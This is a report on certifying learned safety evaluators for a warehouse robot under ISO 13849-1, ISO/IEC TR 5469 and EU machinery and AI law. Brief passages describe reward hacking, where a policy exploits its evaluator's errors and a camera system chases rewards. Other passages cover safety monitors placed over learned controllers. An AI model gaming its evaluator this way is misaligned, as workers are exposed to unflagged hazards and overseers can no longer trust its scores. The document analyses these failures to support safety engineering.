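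If the safeguard depends on electronics, the maker also has to decide how reliable it must be. The maker may use either ISO 13849-1, which expresses reliability as a performance level from a to e, or IEC 62061, which adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to machinery and uses safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Equivalent to one failure in | SIL |
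|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0001 | 10,000 hours | none |
| b | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 0.000003 | about 330,000 hours | 1 |
| d | 0.000001 | 1 million hours | 2 |
| e | 0.0000001 | 10 million hours | 3 |

The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw that has to stop when someone opens its door. The injury could be fatal and the operator opens the door regularly, but the blade is clearly visible and there is room to step back, so the required level is d. In the crate case the injury is also serious, and a worker has almost no chance of avoiding a crate that falls from a high shelf. The required level is therefore d if people seldom use the aisle and e if they use it often.

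The maker then has to show that the safeguard achieves the level, and for parts that wear out this is a matter of arithmetic. A light curtain normally acts through a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that disconnects the motor. Lundteigen uses one for which 10% of a batch would have failed dangerously after 2 million operations. If it operates once a minute for 16 hours a day, that makes 350,400 operations a year:

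mean time to dangerous failure = 2,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 350,400) ≈ 57 years

A year has 8,760 hours, so the contactor fails dangerously about 0.000002 times an hour, which is too often for level d. If automatic self-checks detect 75% of these failures and stop the machine each time, 0.0000005 undetected failures an hour remain, which is below the limit. The maker repeats the calculation for the light beams and the controller and adds the three rates, because the whole function fails if any one of these parts does. ISO 13849-1 also restricts how the parts may be arranged, and level e requires a second channel that keeps working when the first breaks down.

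Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. If a programmer forgets to check one of the beams after a restart, the mistake is there from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call this a systematic failure. *Systematic and random error in systems*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes IEC 61508's explanation that engineers can predict random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy but not systematic failures, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict.

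The standards therefore regulate how a company develops safety software. According to *Safety-related application software for machinery*, a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), the essential requirement is a structured development process. The company writes down what the function must do, divides the program into modules, tests them and controls every later change. It must also prevent users from altering the program and show that the machine's ordinary software cannot block or delay the safety function. The current edition of ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), has a new chapter on software and an annex on avoiding software faults.

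### Why a learned evaluator does not fit

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

One reason is the lack of a full specification. For a light curtain, an engineer can write that the power must go off within a set time after anything breaks a beam, and a tester can check that it does. In machine learning, as TR 5469 explains, the choice of training data replaces such written requirements. In the crate case, nobody specified that a crate may stick out by at most 2 cm, so testers have no such requirement to check the evaluator against. Repairs are also hard to isolate. A developer might add a thousand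 pictures of overhanging crates to the training data, but this can also change the evaluator's results for tilted or damaged crates, and the developer cannot test the effect on each risk separately.

A learned evaluator's error rate also depends on where the robot works. A contactor wears out at much the same rate in any dry warehouse, but an evaluator can become less accurate when the lighting changes or a technician replaces a camera with a newer model, a problem engineers call data drift. Lee and colleagues found that the same evaluator's average error was about fourteen times higher on one collection of recordings than on another. A single failure rate on a data sheet would therefore mean little without a description of the test conditions.

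Inspecting the code also helps less. In a conventional program, the branches roughly correspond to the cases in the specification, so a tester who has run every branch has covered much of what the program is supposed to do. A neural network performs largely the same arithmetic on every image, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A tester can therefore run every line of the code on one image and learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next.

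Under TR 5469, Class I covers technology that a company can develop and review under existing standards, such as the code libraries that carry out a model's arithmetic. Class II covers technology that needs additional methods, and Class III covers technology for which no adequate methods are known. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

### The crate robot in numbers

Suppose the robot places 60 crates an hour, 1 placement in 1,000 leaves a crate dangerously overhanging, and the run-time evaluator approves 5% of those dangerous placements. That false-positive rate would be close to the best Liang and colleagues measured.

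60 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.003 unsafe placements approved per hour

This is about one every two weeks of continuous work. The ceiling for level d is 0.000001 an hour, which is 3,000 times lower. The evaluator would have to approve fewer than 1 in 60,000 unsafe placements to get below that ceiling with the same policy.

The 5% must be based on the mistakes this policy makes, because a policy that learned from the same evaluator may exploit the evaluator's errors. In the worst case, the evaluator would approve all of the policy's mistakes, and the rate would rise to 0.06 an hour.

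Adding a second evaluator would not be enough to meet the ceiling. If two evaluators each missed 5% independently, both would miss only 0.25%, and the rate would fall to 0.00015 an hour, which is still 150 times the ceiling. Two evaluators that share a camera are also not independent, because its images don't show the back of the shelf. TR 5469 recommends that redundant models differ in their training data, labelling rules, development teams and sensors. In the crate case, a different sensor position would matter most.

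The maker could try to demonstrate the level d ceiling by running the robot and counting failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be no higher than 5%, which gives T ≈ 3 ÷ λ. With λ = 0.000001, the test must run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot would need more than 340 years, and a thousand robots would need about four months. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

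These comparisons are only illustrative, because Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, describe the hourly figures as measures for random hardware failures, and an evaluator's misjudgement is a systematic failure. The maker of a light curtain does not test its software for 3 million hours either. Conventional software is exempt from the hourly figures because its developers followed a process that gives some confidence in the result, but large parts of that process have no equivalent for a trained model. The worker's risk still depends on how often overhanging crates get through, whatever the cause.

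### Guidance and draft standards in late 2026

TR 5469 sorts AI by how it is used as well as by class. Level A covers AI within a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that a company uses only to develop such a system. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safeguard has to act. Level D covers AI that the company has separated from the safety function so that it does not affect it. The AI can keep learning during operation only at level D.

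In the run-time version of the crate case, the evaluator belongs to level A if the maker relies on it to prevent crates from falling. In the training and release versions, it could belong to level B if the policy is part of a safety-related system. The engineering guidance can therefore apply to an evaluator that never leaves the policy supplier's servers, even though it fits poorly into the legal definitions.

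The guidance also covers reward hacking. In its example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people follows the same people around and misses events elsewhere. TR 5469 suggests using an independent system to check whether the rewards were deserved, or a separately trained reward function based only on the desired outcome. Luo and colleagues' later drawer experiment gives reason to doubt that separate training is enough, because Robometer was also a separate model.

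The guidance in TR 5469 is informative rather than mandatory, as the testing company Nemko points out, and serves as a basis for a stricter document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1 of TS 22440, describes requirements for three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Companies are to use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. A maker preparing a robot for sale in March 2027 will probably have to work from the 2024 guidance and these drafts.

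The standards for particular kinds of robot do not fill the gap. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in Part 1 and their installation in a workplace in Part 2. The revision incorporated an earlier specification's limits on force and pressure when robots touch people. These limits concern the contact itself, so a robot can meet them whether its movements come from a program or a learned policy. ISO 10218 relies on ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 for the reliability of safety functions, so a learned safety function faces the same difficulties under ISO 10218.

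ISO 10218 also leaves out the risks of mobility, as the British standards body BSI noted when it argued for a new standard. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that have to balance actively. The maker of the crate robot, which has wheels and an arm, would probably have to combine the two standards. Neither seems likely to contain a rule about how far a crate may stick out over the next aisle.

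The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots that balance on legs or wheels, in workplaces with restricted or no public access. Its scope depends on how a robot keeps its balance and does not mention machine learning. The draft was at the committee stage in June 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel project to adopt the standard as a European one.

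### A coded monitor over a learned controller

Robot makers usually avoid these difficulties by keeping the learned model out of the safety function. The policy outputs a movement command, and a short coded program checks it against fixed limits and overrides it if it exceeds them. In the simplest case, a speed limiter, the program caps the commanded speed at the limit for the current distance to the nearest person.

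An engineer can derive that limit from the braking distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the rate of braking. A robot that travels at 2 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene before a person is that close, and earlier if the person is walking towards the robot.

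Such a monitor consists of a distance scanner, a small program and the brakes, so the maker can justify it as it would a light curtain. TR 5469 calls this arrangement a "safety cage". If the monitor covers every serious hazard, the policy and the evaluator drop to level C or D, and the maker does not have to prove that a neural network is reliable.

Tight limits, however, can restrict the learned policy so much that it behaves like the limiter, and then the maker gains little from having a learned policy. The monitor also needs a safe state to put the robot in. A robot arm on a fixed base can often stop safely, but a humanoid that loses power may fall over, possibly onto the person the monitor was meant to protect.

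In the crate case, a monitor for speed, force and distance would not have detected the danger, because the danger came from the crate's position.

An engineer could have written a rule for this hazard too. If all crates and shelves have standard sizes, the sensors in the robot's joints can show how far the arm has pushed the crate, and the robot does not need to see the back edge:

overhang = gap between shelf front and crate + length of crate − depth of shelf

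With a gap of 35 cm, a 40 cm crate and a 60 cm shelf, the overhang is 15 cm, and the monitor keeps the gripper closed. The rule fails if the crates vary in size or if the robot misjudges its position relative to the shelf. There were also simpler precautions. Following the order of preference in ISO 12100, the maker would ask whether heavy crates belong on high shelves at all. A steel bar along the back of the shelf would have stopped the crate without any software.

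A coded monitor can catch only hazards that someone identified in advance and found a way to measure. A learned evaluator is attractive because it might also catch some of the others.

### Whether to certify learned functions

Agility Robotics, an American company whose robots work in warehouses and factories, has made this a practical question. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company's earlier humanoids had to work behind barriers. The new Digit 5, which Agility presented in September, uses AI and additional sensors to detect people nearby, and a software-based safety control makes it stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, more than a year before ISO 25785-1 is due.

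A safety function extends from the sensor to the motor, so a coded program that makes the robot sit down is only as reliable as the detection that triggers it. If a conventional scanner also detects people, the maker can base its safety case on the scanner. If only a learned model can detect them, the model is part of the safety function, and somebody has to decide whether its error rate is acceptable.

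The safety argument for certifying such models is that robots may be more dangerous without them. In the invented figures for the crate robot, the evaluator stops 95% of the unsafe placements, so removing it without a replacement would leave 20 times as many overhanging crates on the shelves. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, makes a commercial argument in the Bloomberg report that Claims Journal republished. He says nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

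A maker can install a learned evaluator without having it certified as a safety function. TR 5469 allows for AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical, and places it at level C. The maker then has to reach an acceptable level of risk by other means, such as barriers, without relying on the evaluator. Certification matters when the maker wants to remove those barriers, which is also when the evidence has to be strongest.

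Supporters of certification can fairly object that 3 million hours is a misleading standard of proof, because most of those hours would pass without an unsafe placement and so reveal little about the evaluator. The maker could instead create unsafe placements on purpose, and TR 5469 describes overrepresenting rare but severe events as appropriate. If 1 placement in 1,000 is unsafe, 3 million hours contain about 180,000 unsafe placements. A test rig that stages 60 an hour would produce that many in 3,000 hours, or about four months, and ten rigs would need less than two weeks.

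This approach is reliable only if the staged placements resemble those in the warehouse. TR 5469 accepts that developers can calculate a confidence interval for the error rate, but only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the conditions of use, and it rules out a hard upper bound. The results also apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If the supplier retrains the evaluator to correct one mistake, the maker cannot assume that the old results still hold.

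Field experience is still far too short to replace such tests. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that record would support only an upper limit of about 0.00005 such failures an hour, which corresponds to level a. The earlier models worked behind barriers, so the hours also provide little evidence of how well the Digit 5 detects people in the open.

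Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their enclosures within 18 months and considers the standards for them far from ready. He warns that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot handles the rare, ambiguous situations that determine whether it is safe. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who wants makers to show how they collect failures and learn from them. iMerit has a commercial interest in that recommendation, but the experiments with reward models support Cass on the shortage of recorded failures.

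The case for certification is strongest when the learned function has a narrow task. A model might only check whether a crate extends beyond the shelf's back edge, using a camera behind the shelf, fixed model weights and a known range of crates. Its maker can define the failure and stage it thousands of times. The evaluator in the crate case scores any task that someone can describe in a sentence, so its maker would have to list every way each task could injure someone before staging the failures.

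## When the Machinery Regulation treats a learned evaluator as a safety function

The maker of the crate robot may have to submit the evaluator to a notified body before it can declare the robot safe. Under the Machinery Regulation, this depends on whether the evaluator ensures a safety function and whether its behaviour is "self-evolving". The Regulation defines "safety function" but not "self-evolving", and lawyers and testing companies disagree about what the second term covers.

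### Safety functions and safety components

In Article 3(4) of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union defines a safety function by its purpose, so two copies of the same program can have different legal status. An evaluator's check on how a robot places crates is a safety function if the maker identifies falling crates as a hazard in its risk assessment and relies on the check to prevent them, but not if the maker uses it because customers complain about untidy shelves.

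A maker could try to avoid the stricter rules by describing every learned check as quality control. The maker would then need some other protection against falling crates, such as a steel bar behind the shelf. Otherwise, its documents would show a hazard with no protection against it, and the maker could not honestly declare that the robot meets the requirements.

"Safety component" is a narrower term. Article 3(3) defines it as a physical or digital component, including software, whose purpose is to fulfil a safety function and whose failure endangers people. The supplier must also place the component on the market independently, and the machine must be able to work without it or with a normal component in its place. A light curtain qualifies because firms sell it separately to protect people and a press will run without one. The crate robot's gripper does not qualify because the robot cannot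 do its job without a gripper.

The run-time evaluator probably meets the last condition, because the robot would still stack crates if the maker deleted the line of code that makes the gripper wait for a score. This is less clear if the evaluator also chooses between candidate movements, because the robot then needs it to act. The maker could still argue that an ordinary selection rule could replace the evaluator.

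Whether an evaluator is sold independently depends on how the robot maker obtained it. Licensing a ready-made evaluator probably counts as placing it on the market, because supplying it commercially for use is enough. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, support this. Recital 19 of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) treats software as a safety component if it performs a safety function and its supplier places it on the market independently. An evaluator that the robot maker trained for its own robot is part of the robot.

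The condition about purpose excludes most of the evaluators in the experiments because their developers built them to score task success. A robot maker that uses one as a safeguard gives it a purpose its supplier never intended. A supplier that sells a safety component under its own name is a manufacturer under the Regulation and must carry out its own conformity assessment, but one that sells a general scoring model has no such duty.

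### Self-assessment or a notified body

Part A of Annex I lists six categories of products for which, as the European Parliament summarises, third-party assessment is compulsory. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. Point 5 covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, where those systems have not been placed on the market independently. Under point 6, the third-party assessment is limited to the embedded system, so the notified body would examine the crate robot's placement check but not its wheels.

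Part B contains 19 categories, mostly saws, presses and other dangerous machines. It also includes devices that detect people, such as light curtains, and "logic units to ensure safety functions", such as the controller that cuts the power when someone breaks a beam. Article 25 sets out which procedures a manufacturer may use:

| Procedure | What happens | Part A | Part B | Not in Annex I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
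| Internal production control (module A) | The manufacturer assesses the product alone | No | Only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all relevant requirements | Yes |
| Type examination (modules B and C) | A notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer ensures that each unit matches it | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Full quality assurance (module H) | A notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's quality system | Yes | Yes | Not required |
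| Unit verification (module G) | A notified body examines each unit | Yes | Yes | Not required |

Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. Unit verification would be expensive for a robot built in series. Type examination suits an evaluator that rarely changes. A maker that often retrains its evaluator might prefer full quality assurance, because the notified body then assesses how the maker develops and tests each version.

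Coded safeguards may still need outside assessment. If the standards for a Part B product are late or incomplete, the manufacturer cannot use module A. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the chairman of a standards committee asked whether such products would be exempt, and the Commission replied that this was not legally possible. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) repeat the point and add that manufacturers may need to involve notified bodies where standards do not yet cover the new requirements on protection against hacking.

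The difference between coded and learned safeguards is greatest when the robot maker builds the safeguard into its own machine. Part B has no entry for embedded systems equivalent to point 6. A maker that writes its own speed limiter and installs it in its robot is not selling a logic unit, so the limiter alone does not bring the robot into Annex I. The maker can assess the robot itself, even without a harmonised standard. If the maker replaces the limiter with a self-evolving learned model, it needs a notified body for that model.

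The legislator's reasons appear in Article 6(7), which sets the test for Part A. A category belongs there if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four further conditions: a record of accidents, a record of manufacturers misapplying the standards, a lack of harmonised standards, or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology. Learned evaluators meet the last two. The Commission asked for standards on AI-powered safety features in January 2025, but that April the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on them. He suggested that few machines used such systems.

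Recital 54 explains the choice by naming data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as characteristics of self-evolving systems that could make harm more likely and more severe. Before the Commission proposed the Regulation, there was also concern that manufacturers might be unable to assess a machine-learning application fully before sale, and that later software updates could change how a machine behaves.

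The Commission can move learned safeguards from Part A to Part B by delegated act, which would allow self-assessment once suitable standards exist. It must consider accident data when it decides, but such data will be scarce if few machines have learned safety functions.

### Whether a model with fixed weights is self-evolving

Most developers train an evaluator and fix its weights, the learned numbers that determine its scores, before supplying it. It then scores on the same basis until someone installs a new version. A few systems continue to learn while in use. The narrow reading of "self-evolving behaviour" covers only these few, while the broad reading also covers models that stopped learning before sale.

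In *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a set of slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke, Launer and Karrasch (2026) take the narrow view that the Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour exclude any system that has finished training and no longer develops. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies, reaches the same conclusion in *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), and considers fully trained systems especially important in practice. It published the paper to argue against removing machinery and other products from the direct scope of the AI Act. The narrow reading helped that argument because it made the Machinery Regulation look inadequate on its own.

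The wording gives the narrow reading considerable support. Points 5 and 6 require both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning. If every trained model were self-evolving, the first requirement would add nothing to the second. Annex III also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards that arise during its life from an intended evolution of its behaviour, but a model with fixed weights has no learning phase after sale.

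Recital 55 clearly excludes a coded speed limiter and clearly includes a model that keeps learning, but it does not settle whether an evaluator that is fixed after training is excluded. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Launer and Karrasch list these as two separate exclusions, but the recital joins them with "and". A fixed evaluator meets the first condition because it can no longer learn. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because its ability to recognise a well-placed crate came from training rather than programming.

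The German and French versions do not resolve the question either, because their terms are as ambiguous as the English. The German text has "selbstentwickelnd" (self-developing), and the French recital, which UNM (2025) quotes in a guide for manufacturers, has "autoévolutif".

The testing company Intertek (2025) supports the broad reading. It argues that the Regulation is concerned with what a system can do, not when it learned to do it. A fixed neural network responds to images it has never seen, using patterns that no engineer wrote down, and Intertek regards this as evolved behaviour. It expressly includes models that a developer trains by reinforcement learning and then freezes. Intertek's own short summary, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, is more cautious and says only that such models "may" be covered. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit if more were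 compulsory.

The better arguments for the broad reading come from the law's purpose. Of the four characteristics in Recital 54, data dependency and opacity apply to a fixed model as much as to one that keeps learning. DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German accident insurers, says that AI systems are deterministic at their core, but that classical methods still cannot rigorously prove them safe because tiny changes in conditions can affect how they behave. A notified body would therefore have something to examine even if the weights never changed.

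Another objection to the narrow reading is that, by covering only systems that keep learning, points 5 and 6 would apply mainly to designs that TR 5469 already rules out for safety functions. The learned safeguards that makers want to sell would avoid compulsory assessment. A supporter of the narrow reading can reply that the legislator may have wanted to catch exactly the dangerous designs that keep learning, and that a court should not rewrite a clear phrase to cover more systems.

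The narrow reading fits the wording more naturally, but a maker that relies on it takes a considerable risk. If the maker does its own assessment of the evaluator and the broad reading is right, every robot it sold lacked a compulsory assessment, and authorities could order corrective action or a recall. If it uses a notified body and the narrow reading is right, it has only paid for an unnecessary certificate.

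An official answer is overdue. By April 2025, the notified bodies had set up a working group on AI-powered safety features, but the Commission could not yet say how they would handle assessments that involve both machinery and AI. The guide the Commission is preparing should be more helpful. The Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025) describes a 41-member subgroup on AI-powered safety functions and software as a safety component, with three drafting teams due to produce texts by 12 January 2026.

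The editorial group had still not fully approved those texts in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an overview from a company that sells compliance software. The expert group endorsed four other chapters on 5 November, including one on protection against hacking. Even a finished chapter on AI would not be legally binding. The Commission told the expert group in 2025 that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

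The dispute matters less for some evaluators that suppliers sell separately. If a learned safety component counts as a logic unit or a device that detects people, it falls into Part B even on the narrow reading. The supplier could then self-assess only if harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements. No such standard for learned evaluators seems close, so the supplier would need a notified body on either reading. The narrow reading would most benefit a robot maker that embeds its own fixed evaluator.

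### Design duties for the robot's control system

A robot must meet the essential requirements in Annex III whether or not a notified body examines it. Several of these requirements affect learned evaluators directly.

The risk assessment required by Part B, point 1 of that annex must cover hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, from self-evolving behaviour changing as intended. Recital 32 adds software updates that the maker already has in mind. If the crate robot's maker plans to retrain the evaluator every three months on customers' recordings, it must consider in advance how a new version could go wrong. The maker cannot predict the future weights, but it can require every version to reject a fixed set of staged overhanging crates before it goes onto a robot.

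Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires, among other things, that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". In the run-time version of the crate case, the evaluator's weights determined what the gripper did just as much as the maker's written rule to open it at any score above 0.9. The maker might argue that there was no error in the logic, because the score was 0.97 and the gripper opened as the rule required, but this defence is weak because the weights were part of that logic. It is also weak because the section contains a general duty to design control systems so that they prevent hazardous situations.

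Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes it impossible to achieve an objective fully, the maker need only come as close as possible. This could help a maker whose evaluator missed a hazard that no available sensor could detect. It would do little to help the maker of the crate robot, who could have used a camera behind the shelf, a coded limit on the overhang or a steel bar.

The section also restricts learning after sale. The maker must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. An evaluator that updated its own weights after every shift would be hard to defend, since the maker would have to rule out any update that made it more lenient towards overhanging crates. The same problem would arise if a warehouse manager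 could lower the pass mark from 0.9 to 0.7 to reduce staff calls, so the safest design locks both the weights and the pass mark.

Further duties apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and they must record data on safety-related decisions. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe. The maker defines the movement space, and the outcome of the crate case could depend on that definition. If the space covers only the positions that the gripper may reach, the robot may have stayed inside it while pushing the crate too far. If the space also covers the load, the crate went 15 centimetres outside it.

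The recording duty covers only software that ensures a safety function, but the duties on movement space and correction have no such limit. On the broad reading, those two duties would apply to the trained policy that moves the robot and to any evaluator that checks it. On the narrow reading, a policy with fixed weights has to meet only the general requirements.

Annex III also requires the maker to design the machine so that users can test its safety functions where applicable, and to describe any special test procedure. An operator can test a light curtain by interrupting a beam and checking that the machine stops. The crate robot's maker could supply an equivalent test in which staff close the aisle, set up an overhanging crate and check that the gripper stays shut. A warehouse that ran this test on the first morning might have discovered the blind spot.

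### Applying the rules to the crate accident

In every version of the case, the robot maker is the manufacturer because it sells the robot under its own name. It remains the manufacturer even if it delivers the robot without its software, because a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application is already machinery under Article 3(1)(f). Recital 19 includes that software in the machine's conformity assessment. Section 1.3.3 of Annex III also requires the maker to take precautions against falling objects, whatever kind of program controls the arm.

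In the run-time version, the check that keeps the gripper closed is a safety function if the maker relies on it to prevent crates from falling. If the maker trained the evaluator, point 6 applies under the broad reading, and a notified body must examine the check. Under the narrow reading, point 6 does not apply because the weights are fixed, so the maker can assess the check without a notified body.

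But in this case the maker licensed the evaluator from a supplier. On the broad reading, if the supplier sold it as a safety component, the supplier must obtain the certificate. Under Recital 54, the robot maker then does not need a second certification merely because its robot embeds the component. This does not make the whole robot compliant. A certificate for an evaluator with a clear view would be little use on a robot whose camera faces the front of the shelf, and under Recital 33 the manufacturer should assess how components depend on one another.

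Read literally, neither point 5 nor point 6 covers a general scoring model that its supplier has already sold to other customers. The model is not a safety component under point 5, because the supplier did not intend it to protect anyone, and point 6 covers only systems that nobody has placed on the market independently. A sensible way to close this gap is to treat the maker's whole check as the system, including the camera, the evaluator, the pass mark and the gripper lock. Point 6 would then apply, because nobody has sold that combination separately. This reading also fits Recital 54, which calls for third-party assessment whether the safety component is sold separately or is part of an embedded system.

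In the release version, the evaluator scores videos at the maker's premises and performs no function on the robot. It therefore cannot be a safety component or an embedded system, and does not trigger assessment by a notified body on either reading. Its scores still matter because the maker used them as evidence that the robot was safe. Annex III requires the maker to estimate the likelihood and severity of each possible injury, and an estimate based on ten thousand wrongly approved placements would be badly wrong. The breach would lie in the risk assessment and the robot's behaviour.

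Even less falls under the machinery rules in the training version. The evaluator stayed on the policy supplier's servers, and the policy moves crates, which is not a protective measure. The policy supplier sold neither a machine nor a safety component, so it has no manufacturer's duties under the Regulation. The robot maker remains responsible for a policy that has learned to push crates too far, although the maker may never have known that a reward model was involved.

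The broad reading gives makers an odd incentive to leave out a learned evaluator. A maker can sell a robot with a learned policy and no learned safeguard after self-assessment, provided that the robot falls into no other Annex I category. If the maker adds a learned evaluator that stops most of the overhanging crates and relies on it for safety, the broad reading requires a notified body. The stricter treatment makes some sense because a maker that relies on a safeguard may leave out other protection. But a maker may also respond by leaving out the evaluator, which is worse for the worker than keeping it as an extra check alongside a safeguard that the maker can justify.

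### When the warehouse retrains the evaluator

A deploying company normally has no manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation. It acquires them under Article 18 if it carries out a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. Article 3(16) sets several conditions, and all of them must be met:

- The change takes place after the robot is on the market or in service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
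- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes certain new protective measures necessary. These are either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose the deploying company is tired of unnecessary staff calls and retrains the run-time evaluator on its own photographs of good placements. The new version calls for help less often, but its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 20%. With the invented figures used earlier, the rate of approved unsafe placements becomes:

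60 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.012 per hour

That is one every three and a half days of continuous work, compared with one every two weeks before.

If the robot maker supplied a retraining tool with instructions, the maker foresaw the change. Retraining within those instructions is not a substantial modification, and the maker should have covered its effects in the original risk assessment. If the maker prohibited retraining and the warehouse bypassed a lock, the change was probably unplanned. A maker that said nothing about retraining is in a weaker position, because section 1.2.1 required it to prevent dangerous changes by operators.

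The condition about new protective measures is the hardest to apply to software. It is met if the retrained evaluator is safe only with a rear camera that can keep the gripper closed, because the warehouse then has to add a protective device and change the safety control system. If a steel bar on the shelf would be enough, the condition is probably not met, because the bar requires no change to the control system and stabilises the crate, whereas the definition refers to the stability of the machine. The warehouse could also remove the danger by reinstalling the old version, which requires no new protection.

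A company can therefore make a robot four times as dangerous without becoming its manufacturer. The definition works better for physical changes, such as fitting a longer arm that needs a larger fence. Recital 26 is slightly broader, referring to "new significant protective measures", but a recital cannot replace the conditions in the article. The subgroup on substantial modification has 70 members, according to the Machinery Experts Group's presentation. Substantial modification is not among the four chapters endorsed in November.

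If the retraining meets all the conditions, the deploying company must ensure and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies, and it must carry out the relevant conformity assessment. On the broad reading, this means taking its retrained evaluator to a notified body. If the robot is one machine in a larger assembly and the change affects only the robot, these duties apply only to the robot. Recital 26 also allows the company to reuse existing tests and documents for unaffected parts of the assembly.

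The rule applies to anyone who carries out the change, which could include the evaluator supplier. If the robot accesses the evaluator over a network, the supplier can replace the model without touching the robot. The robot maker is responsible for updates it planned for. If the supplier makes an update that the robot maker knew nothing about, the supplier could count as the manufacturer if the other conditions are met. The robot maker can reduce this risk by specifying the model version in the licence and testing each new version before the robot uses it.

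Importers and distributors face a lower threshold under Article 17. They take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected", even if no new protective device is necessary. A dealer that retrains the evaluator before delivering the robot could therefore be treated as its manufacturer, even though a warehouse operator that makes the same change after delivery might not be.

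## What the AI Act still requires after the 2026 amendment

The EU originally planned to subject learned evaluators to two sets of safety requirements, one in the Machinery Regulation and one written specifically for AI in the AI Act. It changed that plan in July 2026. Most of a robot maker's AI duties now belong in machinery law, but the Commission has not yet written them.

### The plan of 2024

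The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, alongside those products' own safety laws. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the law for that sector. The 2024 version of the Act put machinery in Section A.

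Under the direct requirements, the provider of the crate robot's run-time evaluator (the company that sells the AI system under its own name) would have needed a risk management process, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system. It would also have had to follow the rules on training data and documentation in Articles 10 and 11. Its instructions would have had to state the evaluator's accuracy and any known circumstances that reduce it, so the provider could hardly have left out that the camera cannot see the back of the shelf.

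These duties never took effect for machinery. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July and moved machinery to Section B. For high-risk AI in machinery, only these parts of the AI Act now apply directly:

- Article 6(1), which determines whether the system is high-risk.
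- Article 60a, a new provision on testing in real-world conditions before sale.
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review.

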